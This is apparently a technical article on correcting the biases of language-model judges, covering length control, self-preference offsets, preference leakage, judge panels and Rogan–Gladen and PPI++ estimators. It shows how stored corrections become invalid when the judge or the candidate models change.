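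The manipulation in those tests exploited a weakness that refitting does not remove. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the simplest version of length control raised it to 25.9%. The bad answers were also the short ones, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted a much better result at equal length. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ so that the fit would attribute poor results to the candidate's quality first. That reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

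Ordinary answers have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose fuller answers are better by κ for each unit of tanh(L), and the judge also has a bias of β for length. The log-odds of its verdicts then contain (κ + β) · tanh(L), and the regression can estimate only κ + β, not each part separately. An unbiased judge that rightly rewards fuller answers (κ = 0.8, β = 0) gives the same verdicts as a biased judge on answers where length adds nothing (κ = 0, β = 0.8). Setting the length term to zero removes 0.8 in both cases, although only the second judge needed correcting.

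After an update, the refitted length coefficient φ is hard to interpret. If φ falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the new judge may be less biased, or it may be worse at detecting useful detail. The length-controlled win rate can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it removes the whole effect of length in both.

There is good reason to think κ isn't zero. All of Soumik's judges, even the one that penalised padding, strongly preferred complete answers to shortened ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) splits the win rate into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts through the amount of information. Whether that is a bias depends on whether the user wanted the extra information.

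People prefer longer answers too. The *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists how often each grader chose the longer answer when the lengths clearly differed. Human crowd workers chose it 64% of the time, and the AI judges between 59% and 79%. A rule that always picks the longest answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, almost as often as an individual person did (65.7%). The maintainers suspect that these results reflect how they collected the labels more than what people really want.

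If a team trusts its human labels, it can fit the same regression to them and subtract only the difference between the judge's length coefficient and the human one. Suppose the human coefficient is 0.5, the old judge's is 0.8 and the new judge's is 0.6. The team would subtract 0.3 before the update and 0.1 after it, while standard length control would subtract 0.8 and 0.6. After an update, the team has to refit only the judge's coefficient, as long as the outputs are still of the same kind.

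Human votes may have a length bias of their own, which is why Chatbot Arena introduced style control. Dubois and colleagues published AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 in April 2024, four months before style control, so they compared their corrected ranking with an Arena ranking that still included voters' preference for longer answers. The result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that length should have no effect.

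Style control has the same limitation. Arena later extended it to the tone of answers, which it calls sentiment control, and cautions that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Separating bias from real differences in quality requires pairs in which someone has changed an answer's length without changing its content, as in the padding tests. A few hundred such pairs would show whether a change in φ after an update reflects the judge's bias, but only if the padding resembles the way real candidates write long answers.

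## Self-preference: a correction tied to a pair of models

An own-family offset depends on both the judge and the model that wrote the output, whereas a length coefficient depends only on the judge and applies to every candidate. A full correction for self-preference is therefore a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. A new judge needs a whole new row of measurements, while a new candidate family adds only one cell to an existing judge's row.

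### Reading the table by column

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) built such a table using four families of open-weight models. A judge from each family compared pairs of the families' answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge graded its own answers, so any bonus went to other models in its family. The table shows the average score of each family's answers, counting a win as 100% and a tie as 50%.

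| Candidate family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias when it is measured by comparing different judges' scores for the same family, which cancels out the quality of the answers. Comparing the scores that one judge gives to different families would be misleading, because those scores also reflect quality. The Qwen judge scored Qwen 16 points above the other families, while the Yi judge scored Yi slightly below them, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

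The drawback is that each judge's estimated bonus now depends on the other judges. If an update replaces one of the three judges in Gemma's comparison group with one that scores Gemma 6 points higher, the group's average rises by 2 points. The Gemma judge's estimated bonus then falls from 8.4 to 6.4, even though the Gemma judge hasn't changed. Comparing each judge with human labels avoids this problem.

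### Separating preference from quality

When Chen and colleagues compared judges with their panel of three other models, larger judges showed less self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reanalyses the same data and gives reason to doubt this trend. The paper takes the questions where the panel preferred the rival's answer and compares how likely the judge was to choose its own losing answer with how likely it was to choose another model's losing answer.

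| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge chooses almost at random. Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes favour their own answers more. Upgrading to a stronger judge could therefore narrow the gap with the panel while increasing the judge's preference for its own answers. The excess may overstate the bias of strong judges, though, because a strong model's losing answers are probably closer to winning than the answers that replace them.

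Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by using only pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. Two reference models scored every answer out of 10, and a pair qualified if the two answers' average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured self-preference as how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs, minus a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers. Across 20 models, stronger ones often had no less self-preference than weaker ones, and some had more. Scoring the answers cost $77.81, so measuring a new judge this way need not be expensive.

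In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of writing style by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, repeating the task 30 times. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. Self-preference still varied considerably between individual judges.

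They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that each selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of the selection's true source. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own but didn't lower them for the others, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's but didn't raise them for its own. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

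Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution with any judge, and it needs no stored parameter. It can't remove a preference for familiar writing, which the experiment excluded by design. Awuni and colleagues found signs of such a preference. Judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect, since good writing may also be easier for a judge to predict.

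### Subtracting an own-family bonus

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, recommend estimating a judge's bonuses and subtracting them from its later scores. They had people and nine AI judges score the same 5,364 outputs, then fitted a regression. In simplified form, a judge's score is

a + β · (human score) + γ (if the output is its own) + λ (if the output is from another model in its family)

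Here a measures the judge's severity, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. After accounting for both, γ and λ are the bonuses the judge gives to its own outputs and to those of related models. All four are stored parameters.

The nine judges included successive Claude releases. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost no bias towards their own outputs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own. A team that measured Claude 3 Sonnet and concluded that it needed no correction would have been wrong after the next update. The bias was only around 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1, but the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the ranking was about the same size.

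Some patterns within a model family may last longer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family bias in Llama judges, and Llama had the smallest bonus in the tests by Awuni and colleagues. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong family preference in Llama judges on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while one Gemma judge overrated itself by nearly 11 points. These studies used different tasks, so they don't justify reusing an offset from one Llama or Gemma release on the next.

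A stored correction does the most harm when the new judge comes from a different family. Suppose the correct score for both family X and family Y is 7 out of 10. The old judge scores X 0.30 too high, so the team subtracts 0.30 from X's scores. The new judge scores Y 0.25 too high.

| | Family X | Family Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, uncorrected | 7.30 | 7.00 | −0.30 |
| Old judge, corrected | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
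| New judge, uncorrected | 7.00 | 7.25 | 0.25 |
| New judge, old correction | 6.70 | 7.25 | 0.55 |
| New judge, refitted correction | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |

The old offset still subtracts a bonus that X no longer gets, and nothing subtracts the new bonus that Y gets. The resulting error of 0.55 is more than twice the error with no correction. This result comes from arithmetic rather than a test with real judges. If the new judge still favours X, the old offset is better than none as long as the new bonus is more than half the old one, and the same condition applies to a length coefficient. If the new judge comes from a different model family, the team should drop the offset until it has measured that judge's bias.

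### Family exclusion and judge panels

A team can avoid estimating the bonus by barring judges from grading models in their own family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and never using it in the systems under test. After an update, the team has to check only whether the new judge is related to any candidate, though this can be hard to establish. The paper also warns that the bias may persist because models from different families share training data.

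Exclusion has another weakness if several judges grade each other's families on an absolute scale. Suppose judges from X, Y and Z each skip their own family, and every candidate deserves a 7. If an update makes judge X harsher by 0.6 points, the average scores of Y and Z each fall to 6.7, while X stays at 7.0 because judge X never grades it. X now seems to have an own-family bonus, although its judge has no preference. Three of the five version changes that Sunkavalli measured were larger, relative to the scale, than the 0.6-point change in this example. Pairwise verdicts avoid the problem because a harsher judge marks down both answers.

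Averaging judges from several families reduces the bonus but doesn't remove it. In a panel of four, one from each candidate family, each bonus counts for a quarter. If all four bonuses are equal, they cancel out. With the bonuses that Awuni and colleagues measured, Gemma would keep an advantage of roughly one point over Llama. A candidate family without a judge on the panel would be at a disadvantage because it would get no bonus.

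A panel also limits the damage from an update. If the judge in the X and Y example were one of four, and the other three were unbiased, the stale correction would leave Y ahead by 0.14 instead of 0.55. The panel's composition still matters. In tests by Awuni and colleagues, replacing a balanced panel with one in which one judge shared a model family with one candidate changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Position bias probably explains some of those changes, since the judges reversed 55% of verdicts when the answers were swapped.

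Panels do much less against errors that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, using items that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes in a panel of n judges is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) · correlation)

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges and can't exceed 2.6 however many more the team adds. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges weren't grading their own outputs, so these errors aren't self-preference, and own-family bonuses should cancel better because they point in different directions. But a preference common to all families would survive the averaging.

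### UDA: correcting judges towards their consensus

*Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment* (UDA; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds to a panel of judges a small neural network that brings each judge's ratings closer to the panel's average. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a player's rating and a loss lowers it. For each comparison, the network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It then sets how far the comparison moves the ratings and replaces the plain win or loss with a probability. Because the network is trained toward the judges' average, it needs no human labels.

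Zhang and colleagues tested UDA with ten models that served as both judges and candidates. On their own set of 100 prompts, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average that the other judges gave them. UDA narrowed the range to between 15% below and 4% above. This result is partly circular, because the network is trained to match an average of the same kind. The judges' average correlation with human ratings is better evidence, and it rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The plain average of the ten judges had a higher correlation, 0.89, so a team that can run all ten doesn't need the network.

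UDA would be most useful for a team that can run only one judge, particularly a new one. Zhang and colleagues write that UDA transfers to "unseen domains and judges". They applied the network to new prompts without retraining it, but with the same ten judges it was trained on, so the results support only the claim about domains. A direct test of the claim about judges would be to train the network on nine of them and apply it to the tenth.

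UDA might work on a new judge, because it has no separate row for each judge and a team can generate the new judge's own answers on the first day. But the network has to estimate the bias from how the answers resemble each other, and the relationship between resemblance and bias differs between judges. On Arena-Hard, GLM-4-Flash overrated itself by 90%, while GPT-4o underrated itself by 38%. A new judge's answers alone may not show which of the two it will resemble. The network's weights are also stored parameters, though none is an offset for a particular judge.

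UDA also moves judges towards a consensus that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain why UDA should reduce bias with a simplified model in which each judge's bias moves part of the way to the average bias, which leaves the average unchanged. If ten judges overrate a family by 0.4 points on average, and the network moves each judge three-quarters of the way to that average, they still overrate the family by 0.4 on average. A new judge with no bias would end up overrating it by 0.3 if the network moved it towards the old consensus by the same fraction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

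Judges can agree more while becoming less accurate. Removing the judge's own answers from the network's inputs made the judges agree even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the uncorrected 0.65. Agreement with other judges therefore doesn't prove that the correction still works after an update.

### Updates within one family and preference leakage

If the new judge is from the same family, the team has to decide which outputs count as the judge's own. The old judge's outputs now come from a related model, and the new judge may favour its own outputs by an amount nobody has measured. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues treats a judge's own outputs separately from those of related models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured outputs from both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A single offset for the whole family can't distinguish between the two kinds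 of bias.

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model learned from the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Mistral and Qwen models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then using these three teacher models to judge the students. Its leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under two teachers, and expresses the difference as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

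For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data.

| Source of the training data, relative to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series, such as GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 2.8% |

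So an offset fitted to a student with its teacher as the judge would probably be too large if another model from the teacher's family became the judge. But the bias isn't guaranteed to shrink. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 in a later experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, and the leakage scores for the two pairs that included Gemini were still 17.5% and 18.8%. Other parts of the setup may have changed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the update. Leakage also depends on the pair of teachers, and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

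A team may not know that a candidate is a judge's student, since developers often don't disclose their training data. Asking the judge doesn't help, because judges did about as well as chance at recognising their students' answers. But the answers carry traces of the judge that taught the student. A small classifier was right 82% of the time about which of three students had written an answer, and rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

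Even a rule that excludes whole families would miss these students, because their names place them in another family. Of the post-hoc corrections that Li and colleagues tried, the most effective adjusted the judge's verdicts using a held-out set. It reduced their measure of biased errors, calculated against human labels, from 17.8 to 7.3. The adjustment is specific to the judge they tested, so a team would have to estimate it again for a new judge.

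## Corrections estimated from human labels

A team that has human labels for some outputs can correct the judge's overall pass rate without knowing which biases caused the errors, whereas a length coefficient or an own-family offset corrects for one known bias. The Rogan–Gladen estimator and prediction-powered inference both do this by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on the same outputs. Both give wrong results if those verdicts came from a judge that the team has since replaced.

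### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Suppose a judge marks each of a candidate's outputs as good or bad, and the team wants to know θ, the share that people would call good. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly good outputs that it passes. Its specificity, q0, is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. The judge's pass rate p therefore includes some bad outputs and misses some good ones:

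p = θ · q1 + (1 − θ) · (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J, where J = q1 + q0 − 1

J is Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to AI judges. In their example, a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 overrates candidates whose true success rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. A candidate that succeeds 30% of the time gets a pass rate of 48%.

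In practice, a team has to estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, which is a set of outputs graded by both people and the judge. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini judging six older models. They used a random 10% of the votes for calibration and repeated the test 100 times. The correction reduced the average error in the win rate for all six models. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

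Estimating the rates from so few labels adds noise, and dividing by J magnifies it. With a good judge, the added noise can outweigh the benefit. Lee and colleagues checked how often each judge's results put all six models in the same order as the human votes:

| Judge | Correct ranking, uncorrected | Correct ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
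| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

A team that switched from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-4.1 and had only the smaller calibration set would therefore have got better rankings without the correction, even if it had estimated the new judge's rates correctly.

The human labels may also be more useful without the judge. Lee and colleagues plotted the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, for Chatbot Arena comparisons involving one of the models. None was accurate enough for its corrected win rate to have a lower variance than a plain average of the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the judge can help. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge helps also depends on the task. A judge update can't make a plain average of human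 labels out of date, because the average doesn't use the judge.

A correction needs more stored parameters when the judge gives grades. With six possible grades, it needs 30 separate rates to describe how often each true grade receives each judged grade. For scores on a finer scale, a team can fit a conversion curve instead, as Zhang and Yang did with 40 proposals.

### Prediction-powered inference

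Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added an adjustable weight λ on the judge's contribution. For a success rate, the formula is

estimate = human mean + λ · (judge's pass rate on test outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose people call 60% of the labelled outputs good. The judge passes 61% of those outputs and 66% of a much larger unlabelled set from the same candidate. If both sets are random samples, the labelled one probably contains slightly weaker outputs by chance. With λ = 1, the estimate rises by the full 5 points to 65%. With λ = 0, it stays at 60% and the judge has no influence. According to *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), the version with λ = 1 is the same as the difference estimator from survey sampling.

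PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. When there are many more test outputs than labelled ones, the best value for pass-or-fail verdicts is roughly

λ = θ(1 − θ) · J / [p(1 − p)]

For a judge with q1 = 0.85 and q0 = 0.75 and a candidate with θ = 0.60, this gives about 0.61. If the judge is no better than chance, J is zero, so λ is also zero and the estimate is the human mean. The Rogan–Gladen estimator performs much worse in that case because it divides by a number close to zero.

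The formula is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the judge's expected pass rate is the same on both sets and cancels out. This holds only if the same judge grades both sets and both sets come from the same population of outputs.

Rogan–Gladen needs only q1 and q0 to stay the same, so a team can reuse its labels when the success rate changes. Suppose the judge in the example grades a new batch in which 80% of outputs are good. It passes 73% of them, and Rogan–Gladen correctly gives (0.73 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.80. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 and the old labelled set gives 0.60 + (0.73 − 0.61) = 0.72.

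Lee and colleagues found the same difference in simulations and prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. They treat the rates as constant because evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt for calibration and testing. If the judge is updated after calibration, the two steps no longer use the same judge.

### Old rates with a new judge

Let q1' and q0' be the new judge's rates. Its pass rate on the same candidate is

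p' = θ · q1' + (1 − θ) · (1 − q0')

If the team puts p' into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates and then subtracts θ, the remaining error is

[θ(q1' − q1) + (1 − θ)(q0 − q0')] / J

The bracketed expression is p' − p, the change in the pass rate on the same outputs. It is divided by the old judge's J, so when J = 0.60, each one-point change in the pass rate produces an error of 1.67 points.

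In the table, the candidate's true success rate is 0.60 throughout, and the stored rates are the old judge's q1 = 0.85 and q0 = 0.75.

| New judge | q1' | q0' | J' | Raw pass rate | Corrected with old rates | Corrected with new rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stricter | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| More lenient | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
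| Better at both | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The stricter judge has a higher J than the old one, so a team that looked only at J would approve the update. But the new judge's raw pass rate is 11 points too low, and applying the old correction increases the error to 20 points. The team would do better to report the raw score until it has rates for the new judge.

A change in the judge's severity causes more error in the corrected estimate than an improvement in its accuracy. A stricter judge passes fewer good outputs and fewer bad ones, so both terms of the error are negative and add. A judge that becomes more accurate on both good and bad outputs passes more of the good and fewer of the bad, so the terms partly cancel. Sunkavalli and Zhang and Yang found substantial changes in severity between releases, although they measured scores rather than pass rates.

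Comparisons between candidates can still hold under an outdated correction if the new judge grades both candidates and has the same rates for each. The q0 term cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, so the corrected gap is the true gap times J'/J. With the stricter judge, a true gap of 10 points is estimated as 10.8 points.

Comparing corrected scores from before and after the update can be misleading. Suppose last quarter's system had a true success rate of 0.60, and the old judge's corrected score matched it. This quarter's system has a true rate of 0.70, but the updated judge is stricter and passes only 55.5% of its outputs. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives 0.51, so the team sees a 9-point decline when the system has improved by 10 points.

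Prediction-powered inference has a similar problem if the team keeps the old judge's verdicts on the labelled outputs. With the stricter judge and λ = 1, the estimate is

0.60 + (0.49 − 0.61) = 0.48

Old verdicts cause an error of λ · (p' − p) in the PPI++ estimate, which multiplies the change in the pass rate by λ, whereas Rogan–Gladen divides it by J. With the tuned λ of 0.61, the estimate is 0.53. For pass-or-fail verdicts, neither the best λ nor J can exceed 1, so the error in a tuned PPI++ estimate is never larger than the error old rates cause in Rogan–Gladen.

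To repair the estimate, the team has the new judge grade the labelled outputs. The new judge passes 49% of them, so the formula gives 0.60 + (0.49 − 0.49) = 0.60. The team can keep the old λ because the estimate is unbiased for any weight, though an outdated λ makes it less precise.

Running the new judge on the labelled outputs also provides the new q1' and q0' for Rogan–Gladen, which replace the old rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler notes that both methods can therefore be adapted to a new judge without new human labels. This doesn't require access to the old judge, so a team can still do it after the provider has shut that model down.

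### A calculation with measured rates

Fiedler's data can be used to test old rates on a different judge. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the same answers from two candidates, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each judge saw the candidate's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key was used in place of human labels.

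Suppose a team measured Mistral Large's rates and then switched to Gemma 4 31B. The fourth column below shows the result of combining Mistral Large's published rates with Gemma 4's published pass rates. Fiedler did not report this calculation.

| Candidate and subject | True success rate | Gemma 4, uncorrected | Gemma 4, with Mistral Large's rates | Gemma 4, with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
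| Qwen 2.5, maths | 74% | 75% | 62% | 75% |
| Gemma 3, maths | 74% | 71% | 55% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5, biology | 72% | 78% | 46% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, biology | 77% | 67% | 16% | 57% |

In all four cases, applying the old correction is much worse than applying none. In maths, Gemma 4 was the stricter judge, with a specificity of about 0.75 compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for Mistral Large, so correcting with the old rates made the candidates look less able than they were.

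These figures are rough, because the specificities have margins of error of around 10 points. The 16% is close to meaningless, since Mistral Large's J for those answers was only 0.09. Even Gemma 4's own rates gave poor results in biology, where a calibration set of about 240 questions was too small for judges this weak. The two judges also come from different companies, so the calculation resembles a change of provider more than an update to a new release.

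### The same judge with new candidates

Stored rates can also become outdated when the candidates change, even if the judge stays the same. A judge may detect one model's mistakes more reliably than another's, so q1 and q0 depend on which model's outputs it is grading. Fiedler and Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, both studied this problem by changing the candidates and holding each judge fixed, so neither study tests a judge update. The same error formula applies, with the primes now marking the new candidate's rates.

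Fiedler imagined a team that has labels for Qwen 2.5's answers and wants to compare it with Gemma 3 without labelling any of Gemma's answers. The team estimates each judge's rates on Qwen's answers and uses them for both Qwen and Gemma. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
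| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| PPI++, labels for each candidate | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The raw comparison already had the wrong sign because both judges passed about 98% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. When Rogan–Gladen uses the same rates for both candidates, it divides the difference in their pass rates by J. Because J was positive and less than 1, the correction enlarged the difference without changing its sign. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so the correction multiplied the 12.7-point difference by about 2.6. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so a team would have confidently chosen the wrong model.

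PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead. It also required human labels for both candidates. A team can't avoid labeling both by applying PPI++ to the shared labels, because Fiedler shows that the result is then unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which makes PPI++ equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler recommends checking how much J differs between the candidates before sharing rates. This check can rule out sharing, but passing it doesn't make sharing safe. In biology, it would have shown the problem, since the differences in J were 0.29 and 0.35. In maths, the differences were within the margin of error, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, although the two models were practically equal.

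Li's study is closer to what a development team does because it compares new versions of a system with their predecessors. The systems were 35 public configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. They attempted 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, where a project's own tests determine whether a fix works. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged the fixes without seeing the test results.

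Li picked 20 pairs of successive model versions in advance, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. Estimates of the difference between two versions were off by an average of 3.8 points when based on uncorrected verdicts. When Li corrected the new version's score with rates measured on the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

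Some of that increase is noise from dividing by a small J, which had a median of 0.19 to 0.38 depending on the judge. To estimate this noise, Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on which version wrote the fix. In the simulation, using the old rates multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data. Most of the increase therefore came from real differences in the judges' error rates between versions.

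The result was less extreme for Claude Opus 5.5, a fourth judge that became unavailable before it had graded all the fixes. Using the old rates raised its error from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the fixes it graded.

The more issues a configuration solved, the more often the judges accepted its failed fixes, even when Li compared failures on the same issues. The judges' false acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the configurations than for the weaker half. Li later found the same association among eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, on the same issues.

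A team that improves its system should therefore expect the judge's specificity to fall. The stored specificity, q0, is then too high, so the correction makes the new version look better than it is. However, the pattern is an association across public configurations, so it doesn't show that greater ability causes the false acceptances.

The tests are also imperfect. When Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, it disputed the test result for 23% of them. These disputes were no more common for stronger configurations, so they probably don't explain the pattern, but people have not yet reviewed the fixes.

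Customer-service conversations from the τ-bench benchmark show how a candidate's habits can change a judge's error rates. The benchmark checks whether the agent leaves the shop's database in the correct state. Its written policy also forbids agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, but the database check does not cover that rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often.

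The judge GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. In retail, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude by the database check but almost 18 points higher by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. GPT-6 Sol may have been right about the policy, but it was measuring something different from what the benchmark measures. Error rates from GPT-4o's conversations can't correct Claude's score for a habit that GPT-4o mostly lacks. Across the four judges that Li tested in retail, correcting one agent's score with the other's error rates produced an average error of 46 points.

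Some of these corrections fail visibly by producing impossible success rates. On SWE-bench, 35% of the corrected success rates fell below 0% or above 100%, and in τ-bench's retail conversations 75% did. The published formula cuts such values off at 0% or 100%. A team that does the same should record how often this happens, because an impossible success rate is a clear sign that the stored rates don't fit.

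Li recommends labelling a random sample of tasks for both versions and estimating the difference with PPI++. This works for any judge, but the judge may add little precision. With 80 labelled issues, the 95% interval averaged 14.2 points wide with PPI++ and 14.9 with the test results alone. Two versions of a system mostly solve the same issues, so the judge can help only on the few where they differ.

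### What fixed anchors can't certify

An anchor set can reveal that a judge has changed, because the set's outputs and labels stay the same. But the set doesn't include a new candidate's outputs, so it can't show whether the judge makes different mistakes on those. Li describes anchors as evidence that the judge is stable, but a stable judge's verdicts may still be invalid for the outputs being compared.

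This matters when a team updates its judge and its candidate together. Suppose the team does everything right with its anchor set. The stricter judge grades the old candidate's labelled outputs, and the team stores the new rates, q1 = 0.75 and q0 = 0.90. But the new candidate's failures are more convincing, and on its outputs the judge's specificity is only 0.70. If the candidate's true success rate is 0.60, the judge passes 57% of its outputs, and the correction gives

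(0.57 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.72

The estimate is 12 points too high, even though the rates are exactly right for the anchor set. Grading the same anchors again would give the same rates. People have to label some of the new candidate's outputs to find the error. The team can reuse those labels with the next judge.

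## Corrections made by prompts, helper models and fine-tuning

When the judge changes, a team can measure a length coefficient or an error rate again and replace the old number. Other corrections, such as rewriting the judge's prompt, having a second model review the verdicts, or training a judge of the team's own, have no number to replace, and no formula predicts how well they will work after an update. The team has to run the new judge and compare its verdicts with human labels. These corrections can also be fitted to the old judge's mistakes. For example, a team may have revised a prompt until the old judge stopped making certain mistakes, but the new judge may make different ones.

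### The same prompt with five judges

Soumik compared nine strategies, one of them a plain prompt, using 400 MT-Bench pairs with human verdicts. The strategy that gave the best results combines asking in both orders, under the strict rule, with a prompt that tells the judge to score the answers on five criteria and analyse them step by step. Soumik also tested the strategies on 200 pairs from LLMBar. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

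| Judge | MT-Bench, plain → combined | LLMBar, plain → combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% |
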